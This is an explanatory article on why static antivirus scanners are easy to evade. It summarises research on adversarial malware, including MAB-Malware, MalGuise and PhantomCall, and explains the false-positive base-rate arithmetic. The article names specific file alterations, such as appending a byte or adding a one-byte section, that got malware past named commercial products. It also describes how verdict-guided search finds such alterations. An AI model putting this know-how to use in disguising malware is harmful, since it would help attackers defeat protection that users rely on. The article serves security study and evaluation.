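# Adversarial malware and commercial antivirus: why static scanners stay easy to evade, and how far the false-positive trade-off explains it

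## What are static malware scanning, adversarial malware and false positives?

Antivirus software looks for malicious programs, or malware, on a computer and blocks or removes them. The business was worth about $7 billion in 2022, according to *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Most products do part of the work by static scanning, which means judging a file by its contents without running it. A static scanner can catch malware before it runs and does harm. The alternative, behavioural detection, judges a program by what it does when it runs, on the user's own machine or in a sealed test environment called a sandbox.

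Whether a program is malicious depends on what it does, and nobody can work that out in every case from the file alone. Hamlen, Mohan and colleagues (2009) explain in *Exploiting an Antivirus Interface* that most useful definitions of malicious behaviour are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can apply them correctly to every program. A static scanner therefore relies on features of the file that tend to accompany malicious behaviour. It sometimes flags a harmless file (a false positive, or false alarm) and sometimes misses a malicious one. Adversarial malware is malware that someone has altered to make a scanner miss it.

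### One download, step by step

Vendors keep secret how their products are built. Kaya and colleagues pieced together the usual path of a file from several vendors' public documents. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) similarly inferred much the same order, in which the checks that need the least computation come first and those that need the most come last. Suppose a user downloads a Windows program.

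The product can start by computing the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from all of its bytes, and looking it up. A blocklist holds items the product always treats as malicious. An allowlist, also called a whitelist, holds items it always treats as harmless, such as the hashes of well-known programs. A match on either list can decide the verdict immediately. However, a hash identifies only one exact file. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations in Online Malware Detection* that even a minor alteration produces a very different hash. They add that many vendors therefore use "fuzzy" signatures, which hash chunks of a file separately so that a slightly altered copy still resembles the original.

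A signature is a detection rule based on a pattern of bytes or file properties that identifies known malware. It differs from a digital signature, which cryptographically proves who published a program and that nobody has altered it since. Analysts derive the patterns by taking malware apart. One match is normally enough for a scanner to label a file malicious. Ponte and colleagues contrast this with other areas of security, where a matching rule often only adds to a score.

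If the file matches nothing, a machine-learning classifier examines its features, which are measurable properties of the file. The vendor has trained this classifier on files already labelled malicious or harmless. Kaspersky, an antivirus vendor, has described one of its models, which uses fields from the file's headers, the number and size of its sections, statistics on its bytes, and the pieces of text inside it. The classifier outputs a score, and the product calls the file malicious if the score exceeds a set threshold.

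Files with scores in the middle may be checked in the cloud. According to Microsoft's documentation, when Microsoft Defender Antivirus cannot reach a clear verdict on the device, it sends a small package of metadata to the company's servers. The package can include hashes, the file's size, its publisher and the address it came from, and the answer often comes back within milliseconds. If the metadata is not enough for a verdict, the service can request the file itself, which the default settings allow for ordinary program files. Depending on the configuration, Defender either locks the file until the verdict arrives or lets it open during the analysis.

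Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) follows one file through this stage. At 11:17 local time on 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded what looked like a Flash update but was new ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. The local scan found the file suspicious. Several cloud models that read its metadata did too, but, according to Microsoft, not with a high enough probability to block it, so the service had the device lock the file and upload it. Fourteen minutes after the first download, a tenth customer, in Ukraine, downloaded the same file. By then the service had classified the file by running it in a sandbox, and it blocked the download immediately. From that point the hash alone was enough to protect other customers who had the cloud service switched on. This is a vendor's account of a case it considered a success, but it shows why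 modern products still use hashes. The slow analysis happens once, and after that the product can recognise the same file by looking up its hash.

A program that gets past all of this runs when the user opens it. The product then watches what it does to files, other processes and the Windows registry, which stores system settings. If the activity looks malicious, the product can stop the program, quarantine its files and alert the user. Kaya and colleagues call detection on the user's machine the last line of defence because an infection is already under way by this stage.

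The layers run in this order mainly because the later ones take longer. Ponte and colleagues built an open three-layer detector and timed it. Matching signatures took hundredths of a second and a static model took fractions of a second, while running a program in their emulator, software that imitates Windows, took about 8 seconds. When the early layers could end the inspection only by declaring a file malicious, harmless files had to pass through all three. The average was then at least 4 seconds per file, which they think is probably too slow for production use. To reduce the delay, they tested a second, lower threshold that lets the static model declare a file harmless and end the inspection if its score falls below it.

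Real products depart from this scheme. Microsoft lists well over a dozen detection engines for Defender, some on the device and some in the cloud. One of the engines on the device emulates a program's execution, so scanning and running are not fully separate. The research detector in *SLIFER* (2024) stops as soon as any module raises an alarm and runs a program only when it needs to. Outsiders cannot easily establish how closely any commercial product resembles these designs. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, could not determine how much machine learning the established products contained, and the licence agreements of the four they tested barred them from printing the names. Most explanations of why a product missed a particular file are inferences from its verdicts.

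### What a Windows program file contains

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. Microsoft explains in its specification that the format is called "portable" because it is not specific to one processor architecture. A PE file begins with a small stub kept only for backward compatibility with DOS, the operating system that preceded Windows. Headers follow with the information Windows needs to load the program, then a table of sections, which are named blocks of code and data. The file may also include a certificate in which the publisher signs a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the contents.

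Much of a Windows program file can change without affecting what the program does, because Windows loads the sections listed in the section table, starts the code at the address in the header, and ignores much of the rest. Someone can add data after the last section, insert a new section that the program never uses, fill the gaps between sections, rename sections, or blank out the debugging information, checksum and certificate. Changing the code is harder, but someone can replace a sequence of instructions with an equivalent one. Each of these changes gives the file a new hash, and some also alter properties that signatures and classifiers depend on. For example, an extra section raises the section count and can shift the statistics of the file's bytes.

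### False positives, true positives and the threshold

Two rates describe how well a detector does. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious files that it flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless files that it flags. For a classifier that produces a score, both depend on the threshold. Take a made-up classifier that scores files from 0 to 1, and let it scan 100 malicious and 1,000 harmless files:

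| Threshold | Malicious files flagged, of 100 | TPR | Harmless files flagged, of 1,000 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 95% | 20 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 80 | 80% | 1 | 0.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 flags 19 fewer harmless files but misses 15 more malicious ones. Both rows use the same classifier, and the vendor chooses the threshold.

A detection rate therefore means little without its false-positive rate. A detector that flags everything catches all malware, and Kaya and colleagues point out that even random guessing reaches a TPR of 1% at an FPR of 1%. Researchers often report the TPR at an FPR of 1%, but vendors may work at far lower FPRs because their products scan so many harmless files. Kaspersky trained a network similar to the one in its products on about 300 million files and set the threshold for one false alarm in 100,000 harmless files. At that threshold, the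 network alone caught about 60% of the malware in the company's test collection. Kaspersky's products combine such models with other layers of protection.

Signatures and hashes have no adjustable threshold, because a rule either matches or does not. A vendor that wants fewer false alarms from its signatures has to remove the rules that cause them or pass the matches to a classifier, which makes scanning slower.

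### Adversarial malware

The idea of an adversarial example comes mostly from image recognition. Adding a little carefully chosen noise to a photograph of a panda can make a model label it a gibbon, though a person still sees a panda. Similarly, adversarial malware is malware altered so that a detector classifies it as harmless, without changing what it does.

An altered image has to look unchanged to a human eye, so the changes must be small. Altered malware doesn't have this constraint, because nobody looks at a program's bytes. In *MAB-Malware* (2020), Song, Li and colleagues attacked both research classifiers and commercial products. They required their changes to preserve the malicious function but set no limit on their number or size. An attacker can add a lot of useless material to a file if the program still works.

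The hard part is keeping the malware working after it is altered. A pixel can be made very slightly brighter, but Fleshman and colleagues observe that any change to a byte's value is equally large, and an arbitrary change may leave a program that does not run. Attackers therefore tend to choose from alterations that should be safe, like those in the PE format above, and search for a combination that the detector misses. Even these alterations can break the malware. Song and colleagues applied single alterations to 50 malware samples and compared the altered files' behaviour with the originals' in a sandbox. Only 93 of the 253 files altered with the tools of an earlier public attack framework still behaved as before, compared with 217 of the 225 altered with their own more careful versions.

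Researchers usually measure an attack's success by its evasion rate, which is the share of samples a detector caught before alteration but misses afterwards. A high rate shows little if half the altered files no longer work. Song and colleagues reviewed some twenty earlier attacks on Windows detectors and credit only two with having checked in a sandbox that the malware still functioned.

Small changes are still useful for diagnosis. Song and colleagues reduce the changes in each successful file to the smallest set that still evades the scanner, because that set points to the feature the scanner relied on.

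Adversarial malware in this sense is only one kind of disguised malware. Malware authors have long used packers, which compress or encrypt a program and unpack it when it runs. A packer built to hide malware is called a crypter. Packers also have legitimate uses, such as speeding up downloads and protecting intellectual property, so a scanner cannot treat every packed file as malicious. Ponte and colleagues set packing aside as a separate problem, as does much of the research on adversarial malware.

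### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the detector, including the model's structure and parameters, and can calculate which changes will lower the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the detector's output. This sometimes includes the score, but commercial products usually return only a label.

According to Kaspersky, how much an attacker can learn about a malware-detection model depends on where the model runs. If it ships inside the product on the user's machine, anyone who can reverse-engineer the software can examine it, which is how researchers at the firm Skylight attacked the Cylance antivirus product. If the device computes the features and a server holds the model, the attacker knows which features the model uses but not how it weighs them, which researchers call a grey-box setting. If the device sends only raw files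 to the server, the attacker learns almost nothing about how the model works, and Kaspersky considers this the most difficult case to attack. However, legal restrictions and traffic limits usually prevent vendors from collecting every file.

An attacker with black-box access can still learn from a detector's verdicts, each of which reveals one bit of information, as Hamlen and colleagues observe. They submitted malicious and harmless files to commercial products through a Windows interface that lets any application request a scan, trained their own model on the verdicts, and used that model to work out how to disguise malware. They did this in one round. An attacker can also develop altered files against a stand-in detector and then try them on the real one, which works to the extent that the two make similar mistakes.

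Hamlen and colleagues did this in 2009. Fleshman and colleagues wrote in 2018 that attackers could still evade current products with minimal effort. Two years later, Song and colleagues got some malware past commercial scanners by changing a single byte, and asked why vendors had not already fixed such problems. The products still sell, and industry tests routinely credit them with catching over 99% of malware. Song and colleagues suggest three reasons why vendors may not have fixed the problems: simple features help keep false alarms rare, vendors concentrate on current attacks, and behavioural detection may stop what the static scanner misses.

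## How easily do altered samples get past commercial scanners?

In published tests, from about one in ten to nearly all altered files got past commercial scanners, depending on the product and the test setup. Song and colleagues ran one of the more careful tests, using products installed on virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Three of the six co-authors worked at Avast, an antivirus vendor. The figures below come from the group's 2020 preprint.

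### How MAB-Malware searches

Their framework, MAB-Malware, is a black-box attack that uses each verdict to decide what to try next.

Song and colleagues drew 5,000 Windows malware samples at random from VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with detection engines from dozens of vendors. They accepted only samples that more than 80% of those engines flagged and that behaved maliciously in a sandbox. They excluded programs written in Visual Basic because one of their tools could not process them.

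They attacked two open models, EMBER and MalConv, with all 5,000 samples. EMBER is a set of decision trees that reads 2,350 numbers computed from a file, such as header fields and byte statistics. MalConv is a neural network that reads the raw bytes. They used only 1,000 samples on commercial products, which scan much more slowly. They chose three products that PC Magazine ranked among the best, which they call AV1, AV2 and AV3, and ran the free versions with default settings on Windows 7.

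The "MAB" in MAB-Malware stands for multi-armed bandit, a classic problem in statistics. A gambler faces a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and has money for a limited number of pulls. Playing the machine that has paid best so far is sensible, but another may pay better, and the gambler can only find out by spending some pulls on it. In MAB-Malware, each slot machine is one kind of change together with its content, such as the material that fills a new section. Pulling the machine means making that change to a malware sample, and the pull wins if the scanner then classifies the sample as harmless.

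The framework uses Thompson sampling to learn each machine's success rate. It keeps two counts for every machine, α and β, which both start at 1. A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 1 to β. The counts define a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. Its average is α/(α + β), and it narrows as the counts grow. At each step the framework draws one random number from every machine's distribution and plays the machine with the highest number.

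Suppose one machine has succeeded nine times and failed once. Its counts are 10 and 2, and its draws average 10/12, or about 0.83. An untried machine has counts of 1 and 1, so its draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The untried machine gets the higher draw one time in six. If it then fails repeatedly, its draws shrink and the framework almost stops playing it.

The randomness is useful because a commercial product takes seconds or even minutes to return a verdict, so the framework has to choose more changes before the results of the last ones arrive. A rule that always picked the machine that currently looked best would pick the same one repeatedly while waiting for those results.

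Earlier attacks treated the value of each change to a file as dependent on the changes before it. Song and colleagues argue that this makes the problem needlessly hard, because most changes to a PE file are independent of each other. Renaming a section and blanking the debugging information, for example, produce the same file in either order. Their framework also reuses content that has worked. If a new section filled with a particular piece of a harmless program gets one sample past the scanner, the framework adds that combination as a new slot machine and can try it on other samples. Most earlier attacks filled each new section with randomly chosen material.

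A successful file usually carries changes that did nothing, so after each success the framework removes the changes one at a time and rescans the file. If the file still passes, that change stays out. The framework then tries to replace each remaining change with a smaller one, such as swapping a whole new section for one that holds a single byte. Only the changes that survive count as successes in α, and in most cases one or two were left. Finally, the framework checks that the reduced file still behaves like the original. If it doesn't, the original goes back in the queue.

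### What got through

MAB-Malware's evasion rate against the open models was 97.7% for MalConv and 74.4% for EMBER. Song and colleagues ran two other public attacks on the same files. GAMMA (2020), by Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, copies material from harmless programs into the malware. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best variants, combines them and mutates them, to balance the chance of evasion against the amount of material added. When GAMMA had access only to labels, its evasion rate was 63.6% for MalConv and 50.0% for EMBER. Gym-malware (2018), by Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, did worst, and its learned strategy did about as well as picking changes at random.

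The commercial scanners held up better, with evasion rates between 32% and 48%.

To measure how much the learning contributed, Song and colleagues also attacked the three products by choosing at random from the same set of changes. The bandit method raised the evasion rate by 8 to 9% over random choice for AV2 and AV3. For AV1 the two methods reached almost the same rate, although the bandit reached it sooner. The learned search therefore explains only a modest part of the evasion. Most of it comes from having a set of changes that reliably keep the malware working and being able to scan without limit.

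Adding a single byte was enough to get 33 of the 1,000 test samples past AV1, 32 past AV2 and 3 past AV3. These shares are far smaller than the 32–48% that needed larger changes, but they are still surprising for products that ranked among the best on the market. A byte added after the end of a program changes its file hash and almost nothing else, so a scanner that misses the altered file had probably recognised the original by its hash alone.

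By contrast, changes of a few bytes hardly ever fooled the open models. The framework had to add a lot of harmless material to shift the file's overall statistics, but when it could do so, it evaded the open models more often than it evaded the commercial products. A detector that resists tiny edits can therefore still be easier to evade overall, and Song and colleagues warn against treating that resistance as general robustness.

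Over 80% of the files that evaded one open model also evaded the other, even though EMBER and MalConv have different designs and read different features. The rate between the open models and the commercial products was below 7%. Based on these numbers, an attacker who practises on a free model and then tries the results on a real product would mostly fail.

### What the smallest changes suggest about each scanner

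Song and colleagues also used the stripped-down files to infer what each scanner looked at. They drew up a table of which file properties each change affects, then tested changes from the smallest upwards. Suppose a sample got past a scanner after the framework added a section full of harmless content. If adding one byte to the end of the file works just as well, they conclude that the scanner relied on the file hash. If that fails but adding a new section with a single byte in it works, they conclude that it relied on the section count. If both fail but adding the same harmless content to the end of the file works, they conclude that it relied on the overall distribution of the bytes.

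| Product | Changes that stood out | What Song and colleagues inferred |
|---|---|---|
| AV1 | A one-byte new section; one byte in unused space in the code section | Section count and a hash of the code section; mainly signatures |
| AV2 | A one-byte new section; one byte of a section name | Section count and section names; some machine learning |
| AV3 | A one-byte new section; larger amounts of added content | Section count; some machine learning |

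AV2 and AV3 appear to use machine learning, because adding large amounts of content to files helped them evade both scanners, much as it did with EMBER and MalConv, but had almost no effect on AV1. Files that evaded one of the two also evaded the other relatively often, which gives some further support, since this would be expected if the two share features.

This evidence shows only indirectly how a product works. The candidate features came from open-source detectors such as EMBER, on the guess that commercial products use similar ones, so the procedure could not identify a feature missing from that set as the cause. A single change also alters more than one property. Adding a section raises the section count, but the tool must also adjust other header fields, such as the recorded size of the program in memory. The procedure rules out the file hash as the sole cause, but it can't separate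 the effect of the section count from that of those fields.

Other explanations fit the same results. A signature that hashes a chunk of the file overlapping the end of the code section would fail just as a hash of the whole section would. A rule that looks for section names typical of one malware family would produce the same results as a model that gives weight to names in general. If a product treats certain text from well-known programs as a sign that a file is harmless, adding that text could get malware past it without any machine learning being involved. The preprint includes no vendor's confirmation of its findings, which are reasonable guesses about which part of a file mattered but weaker guesses about how the scanner used it.

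### Earlier tests and the trouble with VirusTotal

In 2018 Fleshman and colleagues made random changes to malware and tested it on four commercial products. According to Song and colleagues, Fleshman's team did not check the altered files in a sandbox, so some of the files that got through may have been broken.

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) summarises several other early tests, which relied on VirusTotal. On one of Gym-malware's test sets, the median number of engines that flagged a file fell from 54 of 65 to 26 after the trained program altered it. Random changes lowered the median further, to 16. Packing the file was the most reliable single change. When Demetrio and colleagues tested GAMMA on 200 samples, the average number of engines that flagged a sample fell from about 47 to about 35.

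These figures count the engines that flagged a file, so they aren't evasion rates. A fall from 47 to 35 means a dozen engines stopped flagging the average file while 35 still caught it. The counts don't show whether those dozen included any widely used product.

VirusTotal has other weaknesses as a test of commercial scanners. Košťál and Jureček point out that vendors may configure their engines differently there than in the products they ship, for instance by leaving out the cloud service that runs suspicious files. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, avoided VirusTotal because it strongly advises against using its engines for comparisons. Song and colleagues avoided it because many vendors retrain their models on submitted files. Uploading thousands of altered samples could therefore contaminate the training data, and it could also spoil a later test, since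 a vendor may already have trained on those samples.

Results for engines on VirusTotal are easily confused with results for installed products. Košťál and Jureček describe MAB-Malware's 32–48% evasion rate as a VirusTotal result, but Song and colleagues had installed the products on their own machines.

### Newer attacks on installed products

Ling and colleagues tested an attack called MalGuise, which changes a program's code. A detector can reconstruct the program's control-flow graph, a map of its blocks of code and the jumps between them. MalGuise changes this graph by splitting blocks at function calls and padding the new pieces with instructions that cancel each other out. To find a good sequence of splits, it searches a tree of possible moves, exploring the most promising branches.

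Ling and colleagues' attack succeeded more than 95% of the time in most settings against three open research models. They then tested it on five antivirus products, using 1,000 randomly chosen malware samples. The evasion rates were 11% for Kaspersky, 32% for ClamAV (the only open-source product of the five), 36% for Comodo, 49% for McAfee and 71% for Microsoft Defender ATP, which makes heavy use of machine learning. Tuning the padding instructions raised the rate to 75% for Defender and 13% for Kaspersky. For McAfee, Comodo and ClamAV, more than 90% of the files that evaded detection had only one altered block.

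The five products faced the same attack on the same samples, but the best missed 11% of the samples and the worst missed 71%, so an average for "commercial antivirus" would not describe any of them.

*PhantomCall* (2026) reports more recent results from a different set-up. The attack inserts small functions that do nothing, which changes the map of function calls that a detector examines. It targeted open research models, and the researchers tested real products only as a secondary check on whether the same files would fool them too. They took 5,029 of the 10,060 altered files that had evaded two open models and scanned them with four antivirus engines freshly installed on 24 April 2026. Bitdefender missed 14.3%, Norton 17.1%, Microsoft Defender 18.3% and ClamAV 74.3%. When they scanned 5,029 files made with MalGuise in the same way, the commercial engines missed 15–16%.

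According to the paper, these attacks leave the original code, text and imported functions in place, so commercial engines can still find plenty to recognise. ClamAV relies on signatures alone, and the altered bytes stop some of them from matching. If this is right, the gap between ClamAV and the other engines measures the value of several layers of detection.

This may be right, but the test can't establish it because *PhantomCall* gives no detection rate for the original, unaltered files. If ClamAV never recognised most of these samples, it would have missed them with or without the alterations. The same applies to the commercial engines on a smaller scale, so 14–18% is better read as an upper limit on how often the alteration itself caused the miss. Two different attacks also gave almost the same rates on every engine, which is suspicious. The attacks may alter files in similar ways, as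 the paper argues, but the rates would also match if the engines had never recognised most of the samples they missed.

The paper also attributes part of the commercial products' success to behavioural detection, but the scans did not run the files, so there was no behaviour to detect.

Košťál and Jureček built a public dataset of adversarial malware, with one part labelled by malware family and the other by type. They ran five automatic attack tools, including MAB-Malware and GAMMA, on tens of thousands of real samples. For each original, they kept the version that scored lowest on EMBER, with some preference for smaller files. In the family-labelled part, EMBER had detected 18,750 of the original samples, and the altered versions of 18,441 of these (98%) evaded it. In the type-labelled part, it had detected 25,204, and the altered versions of 23,239 (92%) evaded it.

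Those figures come from attacks on a weak detector, the 2018 version of EMBER, which caught only 42% of the family-labelled malware before anyone altered it. EMBER2024, a successor trained on newer files, caught 98% of the same originals, and the attack tools had little success against it. Picking the best of several attempts for each sample also raises the evasion rate.

Some of the 70 engines on VirusTotal were very easy to fool. Košťál and Jureček also looked at ten products that the testing organisation AV-TEST had rated as top products in early 2026. Most of these resisted well, though a few were less resilient. Tools that targeted EMBER generally did worse against commercial engines than tools that targeted something else.

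That agrees with the low transfer Song and colleagues measured, and with an earlier result for one of the five tools, AMG. After training against EMBER, AMG evaded it 54% of the time but evaded commercial engines on VirusTotal only 2% of the time on average. When it chose changes at random, it evaded the commercial engines about 12% of the time, so training against an open model can make an attack worse at evading commercial products.

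### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

Two of these tests used the same attack, MalGuise, so comparing them can show how much the test itself matters. The table shows the share of altered files that each scanner missed.

| Scanner | 2024 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 11% | – |
| Comodo | 36% | – |
| McAfee | 49% | – |
| ClamAV | 32% | 75% |
| Microsoft Defender | 71% | 16% |
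| Bitdefender | – | 16% |
| Norton | – | 15% |

Between the tests, the figure more than doubled for ClamAV and fell by more than three-quarters for Microsoft Defender. These changes don't show that ClamAV has got worse or Defender better. Even the two Microsoft Defender rows are not quite comparable, since the 2024 test used Defender ATP and the 2026 test used a local scan with signatures and heuristics (rules of thumb).

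The denominator of the 2024 evasion rates includes only samples that the scanner detected before alteration, but the 2026 denominator also includes samples that the scanner may have missed before alteration, which probably inflates ClamAV's figures.

Another difference is feedback. Ling and colleagues ran their search against each product, with up to six changes per file and 40 rounds of search for each. The files in the 2026 test came from attacks on open models, and each commercial engine scanned them once, so the attacks couldn't adapt to the results. Evasion is much harder without that feedback, which could account for most of the fall in the Defender figure. Outside the laboratory, seeking feedback from a real product can also expose an attacker, because a vendor that receives suspicious files through its cloud service may notice someone submitting hundreds of variants of the same program.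 The risk is lower for a researcher using a free copy with default settings.

The choice of malware also affects the results. Song and colleagues used only samples that more than 80% of VirusTotal's engines already flagged. This ensured that there was a detection to evade, but it also selected malware well known across the industry. Vendors are likely to recognise such malware by an exact hash or a specific signature, and a tiny change can break either match. Newer malware without such a signature would have to be caught by a more general rule, so the same change could have a different effect. *PhantomCall* used malware submitted to a public repository in 2025 but excluded packed samples, which are common among real malware.

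Attacks also differ in the changes they may make to a file. MalwareTotal, an attack published by He, Fu and colleagues in 2024, got past two commercial products 93% and 99% of the time, compared with 17% and 15% for GAMMA, according to the summary by Košťál and Jureček. MalwareTotal can make one of the widest ranges of changes of any such tool, including packing. It is hard to say how much of its lead comes from a better search and how much from packing, which MAB-Malware doesn't use. Results also vary between studies of the same open model. GAMMA evaded EMBER 50% of the time in the test by Song and colleagues and 74% in the one by He and colleagues. The evasion rate also depends on the model's threshold, which differs between studies.

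Some altered files no longer work, and not every test excludes them. MAB-Malware checks each reduced file before counting it. Ling and colleagues ran a tenth of the files that had evaded the open models in a sandbox, compared their system calls with those of the originals, and found that 91–93% still behaved as before. If the same held for the files that evaded the commercial products, the 71% for Defender ATP would drop to about 65%. For *PhantomCall*, 86–97% of files still behaved as before, depending on the model under attack. Altered files often fail because the malware stores data after its last section and looks for it at a fixed position, but the attack moves that data by inserting a new section.

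Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered samples still worked, which they considered outside the scope of building the dataset. They found that one of their tools sometimes returned its input unchanged or gave the same output for many different inputs, and they removed more than 2,900 such cases. Automatic attack tools are research software with many faults, and researchers who don't check for these faults will count some of them as successes.

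Files that researchers built to evade open models mostly fail against the leading products, with a transfer rate below 7% in 2020 and at most 14–18% in 2026. Attacks that can query the product itself do much better, getting a third or more of the samples past several products. The tests can't show whether products have improved, because no two of them measured the same thing in different years. But a product that misses even a tenth of slightly altered malware has a weakness that its vendor could easily find by running the same tests.

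### Three hypotheses

The three explanations that Song and colleagues offer for these gaps are hypotheses, and they put only one of them to any test.

One explanation is that scanners using simple features raise few false alarms and reach verdicts quickly, but they miss some altered malware. An example is the 2019 attack on Cylance, which exploited an allowlist meant to prevent false alarms.

The second is that vendors concentrate on current malware, and real attackers probably use other techniques than the ones researchers automate.

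The third is that behavioural detection stops what the static scanner misses, which they tried out with 30 altered ransomware samples.

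## Why must an antivirus product raise so few false alarms?

Malware is rare among the files that an antivirus product scans, so even a detector that seldom flags harmless files can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Song and colleagues base their first hypothesis on this problem.

### The base-rate arithmetic

Suppose a product scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious, and catches 950 of them, a TPR of 95%. If its FPR is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless files, so only about 9% of its 10,940 alarms are real. If its FPR is 0.01%, it flags about 100 harmless files, and about 90% of its alarms are real.

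The general formula is an application of Bayes' theorem. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of scanned files that are malicious. Then:

share of alarms that are real = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

The top line counts the malicious files that the product flags, and the bottom line adds the harmless files that it flags. Dividing the real alarms by the false ones gives a simpler version:

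real alarms per false alarm = (TPR / FPR) × (p / (1 − p))

In the example, p / (1 − p) is 1/999, so the FPR must be about a thousand times smaller than the TPR for half of the alarms to be real.

| FPR | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 950 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 950 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 950 | 90% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 950 | 99% |

Catching more malware hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. If the product in the top row caught all 1,000 malicious files, that share would rise from 8.7% to 9.1%.

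*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson) makes this argument about intrusion detection systems, which monitor computers and networks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy alone and forgetting how rare real attacks are. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, more than the detection rate, limits how well such a system can work. In an earlier version of the paper (1999), Axelsson put the necessary false alarm rate at around 1 in 100,000 and thought it might be out of reach. That figure depends on how often intrusions are assumed to happen, so it doesn't transfer directly to antivirus products, though Kaspersky chose the same rate for the network mentioned earlier.

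An antivirus product also has less room for error than the intrusion detection systems Axelsson wrote about. A security analyst can look at an intrusion alarm and dismiss it, but an antivirus product usually blocks or quarantines the file by itself, and most home users cannot check whether the file is malicious.

### Rare harmless files

Some harmless files are harder to judge than others, although the arithmetic does not distinguish between them. Millions of people may have identical copies of a popular program, so its vendor and the antivirus companies have had plenty of chances to establish that it is harmless. A harmless file that nobody has seen before is much harder to judge.

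Such files are very common. In *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, Li, Roundy and colleagues studied billions of program files on 100 million computers. The data came from Norton customers who had agreed to share it, and two of the four co-authors worked at Symantec, which then owned Norton. The researchers counted two files as different if even one bit differed. In 2015, about 89% of the program files existed on only one machine, up from 81% in 2012. A product has to judge a file when it first appears, before anyone knows whether it will spread. At that moment, 94% of the files were unique.

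Harmless unique files outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1, even though malware authors often make every copy of their malware slightly different. The largest source of the harmless ones was Microsoft's .NET framework, which finishes compiling many programs on the user's machine and tailors the result to that machine. A server running Microsoft's web software generates at least one program library for every page that contains .NET code, so a single machine can accumulate thousands of them. Unique files also come from tools that rewrite a program to protect it from copying or tampering, software that embeds a serial number or licence key in its files, and interrupted downloads, which leave fragments that match nothing else.

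Most of the unique files came from a small number of machines. Almost 40% of machines had few or none, and over 94% had fewer than 100. The software that best predicted unique files included programming tools such as Visual Studio, so false alarms on rare files are likely to annoy some customers, such as software developers, far more than others.

Li and colleagues built a three-step detector for these files. It first uses the software installed on a machine to predict whether that machine produces many unique harmless files. It then sets aside files whose names and folders closely resemble those of known harmless files, accepting a looser resemblance on machines predicted to produce many. Finally, a classifier judges the remaining files by their names, headers, sections and imported Windows functions. The complete system caught 92% of the malicious unique files at a false-positive rate of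 1.4%, clearly better than either the filtering or the classifier alone.

These rates would still be unacceptable in a product. With 80 harmless files for every malicious one, the detector would raise 112 false alarms for every 92 correct ones, so only about 45% of its alarms would be real. For 90% to be real at the same detection rate, its FPR would have to be about 0.13%, roughly a tenth of what it was. If the false alarms were spread evenly across harmless files, a machine with 1,000 unique harmless files would have 14. The number would probably be lower, because the filtering is designed to help on such machines, but even a few would annoy a developer.

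The 1.4% applies only to unique files, so it can't be compared directly with the overall false positive rate of a product that also scans millions of familiar ones. Still, Li and colleagues remark that security vendors are "prone to" choosing thresholds that limit the false positive rate.

### What one false alarm can do

False alarms do the most damage when they hit files found on many computers. On 21 April 2010, McAfee sent out an update with a detection rule that wrongly identified svchost.exe, a program that runs many of Windows' background services, as a virus. The product removed or quarantined the file on machines running a version of Windows XP. Within hours, that one rule had disabled computers in hospitals, businesses and government offices. Many of the machines lost their network connection and restarted repeatedly, so it was difficult to send them a repair over the network, and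 technicians had to fix many by hand.

Microsoft made a less destructive mistake on 13 January 2023. A rule in Microsoft Defender was meant to stop macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions. After an update, the rule wrongly deleted program shortcuts from the Start menu and taskbar on many business computers. The programs still worked, but users could no longer find them. Microsoft withdrew the faulty rule and published a script to rebuild the shortcuts of common programs. This was a behavioural rule, so false alarms are not confined to static scanners.

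The best-known failure of a security product came on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its Falcon product and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. The update made Falcon read memory it should not have touched, and because Falcon runs at the core of Windows, the whole system crashed with it. This was not a false alarm, since Falcon had not judged any harmless file to be malicious, and a lower FPR would not have prevented it. The episode resembles McAfee's in one respect: a vendor's mistake reached a huge number of customers almost at once.

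Most false alarms are far smaller than this, but they still cost vendors money. A single customer's report can set off a lot of engineering and support work, according to *Details of False Alarms* (2026) by AV-Comparatives, a laboratory that tests antivirus products. The laboratory also warns that a rule that flags an obscure file today may flag an important one later if the vendor doesn't correct it. AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows* states that false alarms can disturb work as much as malware attacks.

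### How test laboratories price false alarms

AV-Comparatives tests consumer antivirus products on clean files as well as malware. In March 2026, Kaspersky had the fewest false alarms, with 2, Microsoft had 3, and Panda had the most, with 54. The laboratory lowers the scores of products that raise more than 10 false alarms, a limit it already used in its *False Alarm Test March 2015* (2015). Nine of the 20 products tested in 2026 exceeded that limit.

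These are counts, and AV-Comparatives doesn't say in its March report how many clean files the products scanned, so we can't calculate exact rates. If the set held 100,000 files, Panda's 54 false alarms would amount to 0.054%. If it held a million, they would amount to 0.0054%. Even the size of the set would give only an approximate rate, because AV-Comparatives counts several flagged files from the same application as one false alarm.

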